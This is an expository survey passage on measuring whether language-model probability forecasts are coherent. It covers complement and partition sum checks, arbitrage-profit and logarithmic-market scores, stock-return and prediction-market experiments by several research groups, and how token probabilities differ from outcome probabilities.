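| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, such as sports records, in five different years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four | Square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

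The complement pairs came from Autocast, an existing collection of forecasting questions. In one pair, the first question is whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and the second is whether they will make up half or less. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs. The average complement violation was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4.

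The percentages can be compared across a row but not down a column. Because of the square root in the last row, a difference of 0.04 between the two products counts as a violation of 0.2, whereas the probabilities of a complement pair must sum to 0.8 or 1.2 to count as the same violation. Part of the high failure rate on Bayes' rule may therefore come from the scale.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to work out the opposite question and then answer both. This reduced GPT-4's strong violations on complements from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but strong violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 percent on Bayes' rule.

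### Writing linked questions automatically

Fluri and colleagues selected and checked many of their questions by hand. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) automated most of this work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which let them test most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of questions each.

The researchers started with single questions from three sources. Over 500 came from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and 242 of these passed a quality check. A language model wrote another 2,621 from news articles, of which the researchers used 1,000. A further 1,000, also written by a model, concern events up to 2028. Each question has a title, detailed rules for deciding the answer, and a date by which the answer should be known.

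Next, GPT-4o combined the single questions into sets for ten different checks. From a question about event A it wrote one about the complement. From questions about A and B it wrote others about "A and B", "A or B", and "B but not A". Two of the checks test sums across a union:

- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

Both equations hold even if A and B can happen together. In the first, "B but not A" can't happen together with A, and in the second, the last term accounts for the overlap. None of the ten checks uses a set of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

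Combining questions at random produces absurd results, such as a question about SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. The researchers therefore used a language model to rate 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. They used another model call to reject sets with faulty logic, such as a supposed complement that didn't negate the original question.

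Paleka and colleagues then put each question to the forecasting model separately. In the simplest version, the model replied with only a number between 0 and 1. In another, it reasoned first, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, extracted the probability from the text. An extraction error in that version could look like a forecasting error.

### Sum deviation and distance

For a partition, the simplest score is the sum deviation, which is the total of the probabilities minus one. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) has a sum deviation of 0.2. The sign shows whether the total is too high or too low. Deviations with opposite signs cancel when averaged, so two sets that sum to 1.2 and 0.8 have an average deviation of zero. To measure the typical size of a violation, researchers have to average the absolute values.

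Unlike the sum deviation, which works only for partitions, distance to the coherent set works for any list of events. For a partition into three outcomes, the coherent forecast nearest to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) is (0.433, 0.333, 0.233). Each probability differs by about 0.067, so the Euclidean distance is the square root of 3 × 0.067², or about 0.115. For a partition into n outcomes with a sum deviation of d, the distance is |d|/√n, provided the correction leaves no probability negative.

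### Guaranteed profit per unit staked

De Finetti's betting argument distinguishes coherent forecasts from incoherent ones but doesn't measure how incoherent a forecast is. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) measures this by the loss that an opponent can force on the forecaster, divided by a measure of the size of the bets. Without that division, doubling every bet would double the measured incoherence even though the forecast hadn't changed.

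There are several reasonable ways to measure the size. If a winning contract pays 1, a forecaster who buys one on each candidate at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 loses 0.2. The loss per unit is:

| Divide the loss by | Size of the bets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most the forecaster could lose on each contract, added up | 1.2 | 0.167 |
| The most the opponent could lose on each contract, added up | 1.8 | 0.111 |
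| The number of contracts | 3 | 0.067 |
| The largest number of contracts on any one candidate | 1 | 0.2 |

In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), the same three statisticians compared these choices. Dividing by what the forecaster could lose oddly gives the same rate of loss, 1, whether the forecaster assigns an impossible event a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. In both cases, the forecaster pays an amount equal to that probability for a worthless contract and loses all of it. Dividing by the number of contracts gives rates of 0.01 and 0.9, which better reflect the size of the two mistakes.

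The choice also affects which bets are best for the opponent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, considered three outcomes priced at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. An opponent who wants the highest profit relative to their own possible losses should sell only the first two contracts. This guarantees a profit of 0.3 against possible losses of 0.7, a rate of 3/7, while selling all three yields a rate of 1/3.

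Andrews and Sarkar divide by the number of contracts, which they call the total stake. Their arbitrage profit is the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee with a total stake of one. To calculate it, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of contracts that the opponent buys on it, with a negative number for contracts sold. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent's profit under outcome j is then

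Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A computer looks for the bets that maximize the smallest of these profits, subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably, and it accounts for all the logical relations among the events at once.

In the election example, the opponent does best by selling a third of a contract on each candidate. The opponent collects (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4, pays out 1/3 on the winning contract, and keeps 0.067. In the stock example, the opponent buys a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a contract on the combined range. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.

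The arbitrage profit also measures how far a forecast is from being coherent. It is the smallest amount x such that the forecast can be made coherent without changing any probability by more than x. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) sums to 1.2, so the changes must add up to −0.2. Some probability must therefore fall by at least a third of 0.2, about 0.067, and lowering all three by that amount is enough.

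We can see why the two quantities are equal by starting from the corrected prices of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, which are coherent. At these prices, whatever bets the opponent makes, at least one outcome gives them no profit. Each original price differs from its corrected price by 0.067, so returning to the original prices changes the profit on a total stake of one by at most 0.067. The opponent therefore can't guarantee more than 0.067, and they can guarantee exactly that by selling a third of a contract on each outcome. Andrews and Sarkar prove the general case with the minimax theorem, which lets them swap the order of the maximum and the minimum.

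For a partition of n outcomes, the arbitrage profit is |d|/n, again provided the correction leaves no probability negative. A sum deviation of 0.2 gives a profit of 0.1 for a complement pair, 0.067 for three candidates and 0.02 for ten. When there are many outcomes, a small profit can come from a large error in the sum.

### A market that adjusts its prices

If prices never changed, an opponent could repeat a winning set of bets forever. Andrews and Sarkar prevent this by limiting the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a logarithmic market, where prices move against the trader. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

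Suppose a model gives an event the probability a and its complement the probability b. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. The total profit is

2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the score:

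−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For the pair 0.5 and 0.7, the score is −2 ln(√0.15 + √0.35), or about 0.043. The trader moves the prices to 0.396 and 0.604. Paleka and colleagues count a set of probabilities as a failure if its score is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match the score of a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning the presidency.

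Paleka and colleagues also use a score based on sampling error. A forecaster could estimate probabilities by simulating the future many times and counting how often each event happens. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimates for an event and its complement would not sum exactly to one if they came from separate runs. The score therefore divides the absolute sum deviation by √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001), where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if its score exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard errors for 400 simulations. The number 400 sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of any model's actual noise.

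The scores rank the same complement pairs differently:

| Pair | Sum deviation | Euclidean distance | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic market | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.295 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The sums of the second and fourth pairs differ from one by the same amount, so the pairs have the same Euclidean distance and arbitrage profit. But in the fourth pair, the first answer implies an 11 percent chance that the event won't happen, while the second gives that chance as 1 percent. The logarithmic score is more than five times as high for this pair as for 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues prefer a score like this because they find it counterintuitive to treat the two pairs as equally bad.

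For a small deviation d, the logarithmic score is approximately d²/(4m(1 − m)), where m is the average of a and 1 − b, the two probabilities that the answers imply for the event. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* derives this formula for a distance that equals the market score on complement pairs. Doubling the deviation roughly quadruples the score, as the second and third rows show. The same deviation also scores higher as m approaches 0 or 1, because the denominator shrinks.

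Failure rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define failure differently. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.65, Fluri and colleagues would not count this as a strong violation, but its logarithmic score of 0.023 is more than twice the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failure.

### What can imitate or hide a violation

The questions may not have the logical relation that the tester intended. One example question from Paleka and colleagues is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts under its detailed rules. If someone wrote the complement from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions "yes", so a model could reasonably give them probabilities that sum to more than one. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and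 still warned that some might describe different events.

A partition must also cover every outcome the model treats as possible. A stock might stop trading within several years, in which case none of the four ranges would contain its return over that period. Andrews and Sarkar told the model to assume the stock was still listed and to reserve no probability for delisting. Without that instruction, a sum below one could have been a sensible answer.

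Rounding limits how small a violation a test can detect. If a model rounds correctly to four decimals, undoing the rounding changes each answer by at most 0.00005. The arbitrage profit is the smallest that the largest correction can be when the answers are made consistent, so rounding alone can't push it above 0.00005. Coarser rounding can also hide a violation. Probabilities of 0.54, 0.34 and 0.24 sum to 1.12, but rounded to one decimal they become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.

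A model whose answers are coherent on average can still violate the rule in single runs, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose the answers for the three candidates average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, so in most single runs it will differ noticeably from one. Averaging the answers over many runs before scoring them reduces this effect. Averaging the absolute deviations doesn't remove it, because they are never negative and so can't cancel.

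Repeating the identical question measures the noise directly. Fluri and colleagues asked each question four times in a version of their paraphrase check and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times and found that 95 percent of the answers from their main model were identical in all five passes. Answers from OpenAI's models still varied somewhat even with the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, set to zero.

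Answers near 0 or 1 can distort the results in either direction. On the logarithmic score, a model that answers 0 for an event and 0.99 for its complement narrowly fails, while one that answers 0.5 and 0.51 passes easily, although both sums are off by only 0.01. If a model gives probability 1 to both, the score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Long lists cause a different problem, because a model that never answers below 0.01 will give a partition of 200 outcomes a total of at least 2, however sensible each answer looks.

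A test can miss incoherence when the model already knows the answers. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure would be zero for a model that had memorized the outcomes and answered 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Fluri and colleagues left out complement questions that would resolve before 2025, because the models might have seen the answers in training.

The tester's software can remove a violation before anyone sees it. It may divide each answer by the total of all the answers, or it may ask the model about only one outcome and subtract that answer from one to get the probability of the complement. A sum of exactly one in a published dataset is therefore evidence of coherence only if the numbers are the model's original answers.

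## Forecasts of future events, asked one at a time

In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system around GPT-4 that came close to the accuracy of human crowds. When a reader asked in an online discussion whether the system obeyed the law of total probability, Halawi replied that it didn't. The probabilities it gave for a yes/no question and for the same question negated generally didn't sum to one, and his team hadn't tried very hard to fix this. He thought future systems should enforce the constraints in some way. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that caps the total for all the candidates or teams in a contest at 100 percent, though a cap doesn't correct totals that are too low.

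Halawi did not report how large the violations were. In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar measured the violations for 15 models, using a test Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

### A hundred stock-days, fourteen questions each

Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns from 15 August to 23 December 2025. They chose this period because it came after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, on 5 August. The returns were therefore unlikely to be in its training data. Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading dates at random and two stocks on each date, for a total of 100 stock-days.

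For each stock-day, the model answered the previous section's 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The prompt didn't name the stock.

GPT-OSS-120B answered every question five times. The researchers calculated the arbitrage profit for each pass and averaged the five results. Each of the other 14 models answered once. They include three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, five of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and several models with public weights. GPT-OSS-120B received about 95 percent of the 365,100 queries. The researchers chose it partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials on other data.

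In the example from the previous section, the answers were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 for the combined range. The opponent pays 0.2611 in total for a third of a contract on each narrow range and receives 0.2722 for a third of a contract on the combined range. The difference of 0.0111 is already in hand before the market opens, and the next return can't change it:

| Next return, in standard deviations | Opponent receives | Opponent pays out | Profit |
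|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |

Raising the first two answers by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three consistent, at 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 (apart from rounding). No smaller set of changes would make them consistent. Andrews and Sarkar present the original answers as a particularly incoherent case.

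### A hundredfold difference between models

The mean arbitrage profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15, and at least 0.01 on 6. The arbitrage profit is also the smallest correction that makes the answers coherent, so on average no answer has to move by more than about a fifth of a percentage point, which is negligible for most purposes.

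At the other end of the ranking, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as high. Making its answers coherent would mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. A complement pair whose probabilities summed to 1.4 would produce about the same profit on its own.

If the models gave four decimal places as instructed, rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Even the lowest of these figures, the average for GPT-OSS-120B, is about 40 times that. A model that ignored the instruction and rounded to two decimals could produce a profit of up to 0.005, which would explain the average for GPT-OSS-120B but not the stock-days with a profit of 0.01 or more. Rounding to one decimal could produce a profit of up to 0.05, still far less than the result for Mistral Small 3.2.

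The models varied much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their mean Brier scores, in the yes/no form, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score, although more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

The range is probably narrow partly because the next day's return is hard to predict, so every model's score includes a large error unrelated to coherence. The Brier score also squares distances, which makes it insensitive to incoherence. If at least one of 14 answers must change by 0.2 or more to make the set coherent, the guaranteed improvement in the average score may be as small as 0.2²/14, or about 0.003.

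The ranking may favor several of the newer models, which could have learned about the returns in training and so received better Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar also left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting. These defaults differ, so the ranking may partly reflect how much a model reasons before it answers. They don't claim that the order would stay the same with other prompts.

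### Questions that link two stocks or several days

The 14 events all concern one stock on one day. In a further test, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of both stocks for a date and asked 14 questions about each. They also asked for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of ranges, such as stock A between −1 and 0 and stock B below −1. These joint questions add equations that the answers must satisfy. For example, the probability that A's return lies between −1 and 0 must equal the sum of four joint probabilities, one for each range in which B's return could fall.

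Without the joint questions, no answer about stock A can contradict an answer about stock B. An opponent then profits most by betting only on the stock with the less coherent answers, so the profit on the two sets together is the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the 16 joint questions raised this combined profit by 0.0024 on average, which is more than the whole profit in the original test. Showing the model a second stock's returns also made its answers about each single stock less coherent.

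Joint questions about several days also raised the profit. Over four days, the four ranges allow 4⁴ = 256 sequences, and the questions covered combinations such as a rise on the first day and a fall on the second. Forecasts for different numbers of days are harder to compare, because every prompt mentioned how many days ahead to consider, and this wording changed the answers. The next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

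Adding questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight events, four about one stock alone and four joint. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events together covered one range of stock A completely. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different range of stock A.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 that A lands between −1 and 0. In a dispersed set, only one joint event involves that range, and any probability from 0 to 0.40 for it is consistent with the first answer. In a linked set, all four joint events involve that range. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.08, they sum to 0.44 instead of 0.40, and an opponent can profit from the difference.

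Profit was higher on the linked sets, by an average of 0.0010 with two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison with two days. The number of questions can't explain this difference. The extra equation may simply expose errors that go undetected in the dispersed sets, so the difference doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. Either way, a test on loosely related questions understates the incoherence of a forecaster whose answers someone later combines.

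### The same events with different prompts

Andrews and Sarkar then went back to single stocks and next-day returns, and varied the way they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events:

| Change from the original test | Effect on mean arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add the number and percentage of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Prescribe a procedure: count the returns in each range, then adjust by judgment | Much higher |
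| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

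When the model saw all 14 events in one prompt, in random order, the incoherence was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore do the arithmetic that coherence requires. But asking about loosely related events in pairs made the answers less coherent, so asking about several events at once doesn't help by itself.

A forecaster who receives only one of the 14 questions could still estimate the probabilities of all four ranges, then add up the ones the question covers. If the model did this the same way in every session, its separate answers would agree. The results indicate that it doesn't do this reliably, even though it can produce coherent probabilities when it sees all the questions.

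The first two rows of the table fit this reading. With the past frequencies in the prompt, every session starts from the same four numbers. Under the prescribed procedure, the model has to count the 60 returns in each session, and a miscount in one session won't match the count in another. The model must also adjust the result by judgment, and its adjustments can differ between sessions. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test these explanations separately. A headline could have a similar effect if the model raises its probability of a gain after good news but doesn't lower its probability of a loss by the same amount in another session.

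Variation between repeated answers explains little of the incoherence here. This model gave the same answer in all five passes to nearly every question, so averaging the passes helped only slightly.

Each irrelevant remark was a note from the person requesting the forecast. A gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent and an expression of optimism had the largest effects. Notes about being scared, having coffee that morning, having savings invested in the company, and having a phone battery at 70 percent led to smaller but still significant increases. The researchers don't list the seventh note, about a love of gambling, as significant.

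Some of these notes might be informative, since a person may have a reason to be optimistic about a stock. A forecaster who uses such a note should still give an event and its complement probabilities that sum to one. This is easy to get wrong because the same gut feeling accompanies every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 0.40 for an event and 0.60 for its complement. If it moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, it gets 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04. That allows a profit of 0.02, ten times the average in the original test.

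Incoherence was also higher for returns on a single day two, five or ten years in the future, with mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively. Because these figures are so close, how far ahead the date was may matter less than the longer and more complicated prompt, which had to include an explanation of the target date and the assumption that the stock would still be trading.

All these variations concern one unusually coherent model and one subject. Mistral Small 3.2 might also become coherent when it sees all 14 events, or it might fail to add them up correctly, and the experiment can't show which. Daily returns are also a special case, because the prompt contains data the model can use to calculate a reasonable answer.

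### Elections, prices and other real questions

Questions about elections or economic policy don't come with a table of past frequencies. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on such questions. They took the questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and built ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of a partition sum to one, an event can't be more probable than another event that it implies, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

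When Filbry and colleagues asked about each event in a separate chat, the models broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of its 30 scenarios. These rates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per rule. The rates also include every set of answers that allows a sure loss, so they don't show how large the violations were.

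Results from prediction markets confirm the effect of asking about all outcomes together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used over 1,300 events from markets where people trade on outcomes such as the winner of a basketball championship. Each model gave a probability for every outcome of an event. When exactly one outcome could happen, the probabilities summed to one, within a small tolerance, in 99.3 to 99.6 percent of cases for all 21 models. The prompts also included current market prices, which may have helped, because a model that stays close to the prices for exclusive outcomes will usually give probabilities that sum to about one.

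These models differed considerably in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.184 for the best version of GPT-5 to 0.303 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1, the least accurate, had the highest rate of correct sums. In the stock experiment, by contrast, models with similar Brier scores differed a hundredfold in coherence. When a model can see all the outcomes together, it can easily produce a correct sum, so we can infer little about the forecaster from it.

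Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how large the violations are when a model answers each question separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered 243 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from regularly updated datasets such as economic statistics and stock prices. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a complement for each question and, where possible, added further outcomes to form a partition of at least three.

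A model acting as judge rejected sets whose logic was faulty, leaving 1,580 complement pairs and 369 larger partitions. The researchers checked 50 of each by hand and found no errors, which puts the share of faulty sets in each group below 5.82 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Yuan and colleagues report the squared sum deviation. Its square root gives a typical size, though one that large violations influence strongly:

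| Questions | Type of set | Mean squared deviation | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | Complement pair | 0.077 | 0.28 |
| Prediction markets | Three or more outcomes | 0.120 | 0.35 |
| Datasets | Complement pair | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| Datasets | Three or more outcomes | 0.328 | 0.57 |

A deviation of 0.57 corresponds to a total of 1.57 or 0.43. The squared deviations don't show whether totals are more often above or below one. Part of the difference between pairs and larger partitions is expected, because errors in more answers can add up.

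The researchers also ran the forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers. The squared deviation fell by 76 percent for complement pairs, from 0.047 to 0.011, but by only 21 percent for larger partitions, from 0.224 to 0.176. These figures give the two sources of questions equal weight.

We can estimate from these figures how much of the violation is repeat noise. If the runs vary independently around a fixed average, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the squared deviation due to noise and none of the rest. Averaging reduced the squared deviation for complement pairs by 0.0357, so noise must have contributed 0.0357/0.9, or about 0.040, of the original 0.047, which is 85 percent. The same calculation for larger partitions gives 24 percent, so most of their deviation would remain however many runs we averaged.

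Yuan and colleagues mention that language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, which could produce this pattern. Suppose a model moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 0.5. A pair of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.74 and 0.26, which still sums to one. Three outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.1. The shifts cancel in every complement pair, but they raise the total in a partition where most outcomes have probabilities below one half. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether hedging caused the violations they found.

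The search tool probably explains part of the contrast with GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied. A model that searches the web may read different articles in different runs, while one that works from 60 fixed numbers has the same evidence each time. Repeat noise measured in one setting therefore can't be used to estimate the noise in another.

Two further tests by Yuan and colleagues qualify the finding that a model becomes coherent when it sees the whole set. In the first, GPT-5.1 saw all the related questions, its original forecasts and its reasoning for them, but revised only one forecast at a time. The squared deviations fell by just 22 percent for complement pairs and 19 percent for larger partitions, so seeing the related questions was clearly not enough to make the forecasts coherent. In the second, the model revised all the forecasts together, from a prompt that listed the sums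 they had to satisfy, and the violations disappeared. The prompts differed in several ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of revising the forecasts together from that of the explicit instructions. The coherent forecasts were slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.158 compared with 0.152 for the originals.

Probabilities may also fail to sum to one when an application divides a question among several models, as some do. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives examples in which each outcome's probability comes from a different model. For the party that would win the 2026 election for governor of New York, three models gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which sum to 1.33. For the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies in 2026, the three probabilities were 0.16, 0.44 and 0.11, which sum to 0.71. Each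 model might have given a coherent forecast if it had estimated all three probabilities itself, so these totals are not evidence that any one model is incoherent.

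## Token probabilities, stated probabilities and the form of the question

A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to one, but the probabilities it gives for Adams, Baker and Clark can sum to 1.2 because each comes from a separate prompt.

Even for a single prompt, the probability of a token differs from the probability of an outcome, because many different words can describe the same outcome.

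### Many wordings for one outcome

Suppose someone asks a model who will win an election. The reply could begin "Baker", "Ms Baker" or "I expect Baker to win". All three name the same winner, but only the first starts with the token "Baker". If that token has a probability of 0.3 of coming first, the probability that the reply names Baker could be much higher.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this affects multiple-choice tests. One question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA"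 a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the correct option is written as "U.S. of A.".

The effect can be large. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the model was about 55 times less likely to write the second explanation, although it is just as good. Holtzman and colleagues also reversed the sentences and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each explanation. Both log probabilities were about −12. The explanations no longer competed for probability because the model was scoring the same words each time.

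Their remedy for ordinary multiple-choice questions is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as the word "because" alone, so that a phrase is not marked down just for being rare. Across different sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this score was the best or tied for best on 63 to 87 percent of the datasets. The score helps to choose an answer, but it can exceed one, so it is not the answer's probability.

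*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by the probability missing from the listed answers:

Σ [P(any wording of the answer) − P(the listed wording)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. Competition can't change which answer comes first if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if "Baker" has 0.45, "Adams" 0.25 and "Clark" 0.20, only 0.10 remains for other strings. Baker stays ahead of Adams even if all of it belongs to Adams. The probability for Adams, however, could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. A researcher who only needs the model's favorite answer can ignore this uncertainty, but one who wants to add up probabilities can't.

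Yes/no questions reduce the problem because a short answer to them can begin in only a few ways. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, described below, the spellings of "yes" and "no" together typically received about 97 percent of the first-token probability.

### A likely word and a true statement

A token's probability also depends on how many other tokens would fit. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "A computer is not an airplane". The sentence is true, but the small model SmolLM2-135M gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "is not", because many other words would also make the sentence true. After "is", the probability was 0.00003.

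To turn such numbers into probabilities that a word is a valid continuation, Richardson and colleagues multiply the odds of the word, p/(1 − p), by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible. The estimate is e^H, where H is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the most likely tokens, and it comes to about 53 after "is not" and 61 after "is". Applying the formula gives "airplane" a validity of about 0.23 after "is not" and 0.002 after "is". (The preprint prints 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from its own formula and inputs, but the contrast is in the same direction.)

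They then tested 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families that had not yet been trained to hold conversations. Two of their five sets of tests concern implications, such as the step from "A Golden Retriever is a dog" to "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". In the other three sets, each test pairs two statements of which exactly one should be valid, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and its negation. If the statements have validities a and b, and we treat them as independent, the probability that exactly one is valid is

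a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

A model passes a test of this kind if the result exceeds 0.5, the value it would have if both validities were 0.5. The result exceeds 0.5 only when a and b lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

Depending on the model, the pass rate was 16 to 23 percent for negations, 49 to 68 percent for exclusive categories (such as mammal and reptile), and 9 to 32 percent for exclusive places (such as Paris being in France or in Germany). Model size made little difference on negations. The smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, passed 18.5 percent of these tests, and the largest, with 12 billion, passed 19.2 percent.

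These tests check the sum rule only indirectly. Validities of 0.5 and 0.5 fail although they sum to one, while 0.9 and 0.4 pass although they sum to 1.3. The pass rates also depend on the method for converting token probabilities to validities, though Richardson and colleagues report similar results with other methods. The statements came from an automatically generated dataset, and the models only continued text, so the results may not apply to chat models answering questions.

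Some earlier evidence suggests that training can help. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained T5 models, an older type of language model, on artificial texts and extracted the models' degrees of belief. These were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent as the models trained further on texts they had generated themselves.

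### Ten questions about three labels

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared several forms of the same question. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For 100 items, the model had to decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). For the other 60, it had to decide whether passages from medical research support a positive answer to a question ("affirmative"), a negative one ("negative") or neither ("inconclusive").

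In one item, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency doctors to feel responsible for addressing it. The hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. Of 100 people who labelled this item for an earlier dataset, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment.

Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. Nine asked whether a statement about the item's label was true, with three statements for each of the three possible labels. For entailment, the statements were that the label is entailment, that it is not entailment, and that it is either neutral or contradiction. The tenth question asked which label applies. Every question began by defining the three labels and stating that they are mutually exclusive.

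The researchers put these questions to two systems. Jev, TypeSafe's closed model, returns a probability with two decimals instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a language model with public weights, which they ran with "thinking" disabled, so it didn't reason in writing before answering. They took first-token probabilities from Qwen for all ten questions. They also asked it to state its probabilities as numbers, but only for the questions about a single label and its negation.

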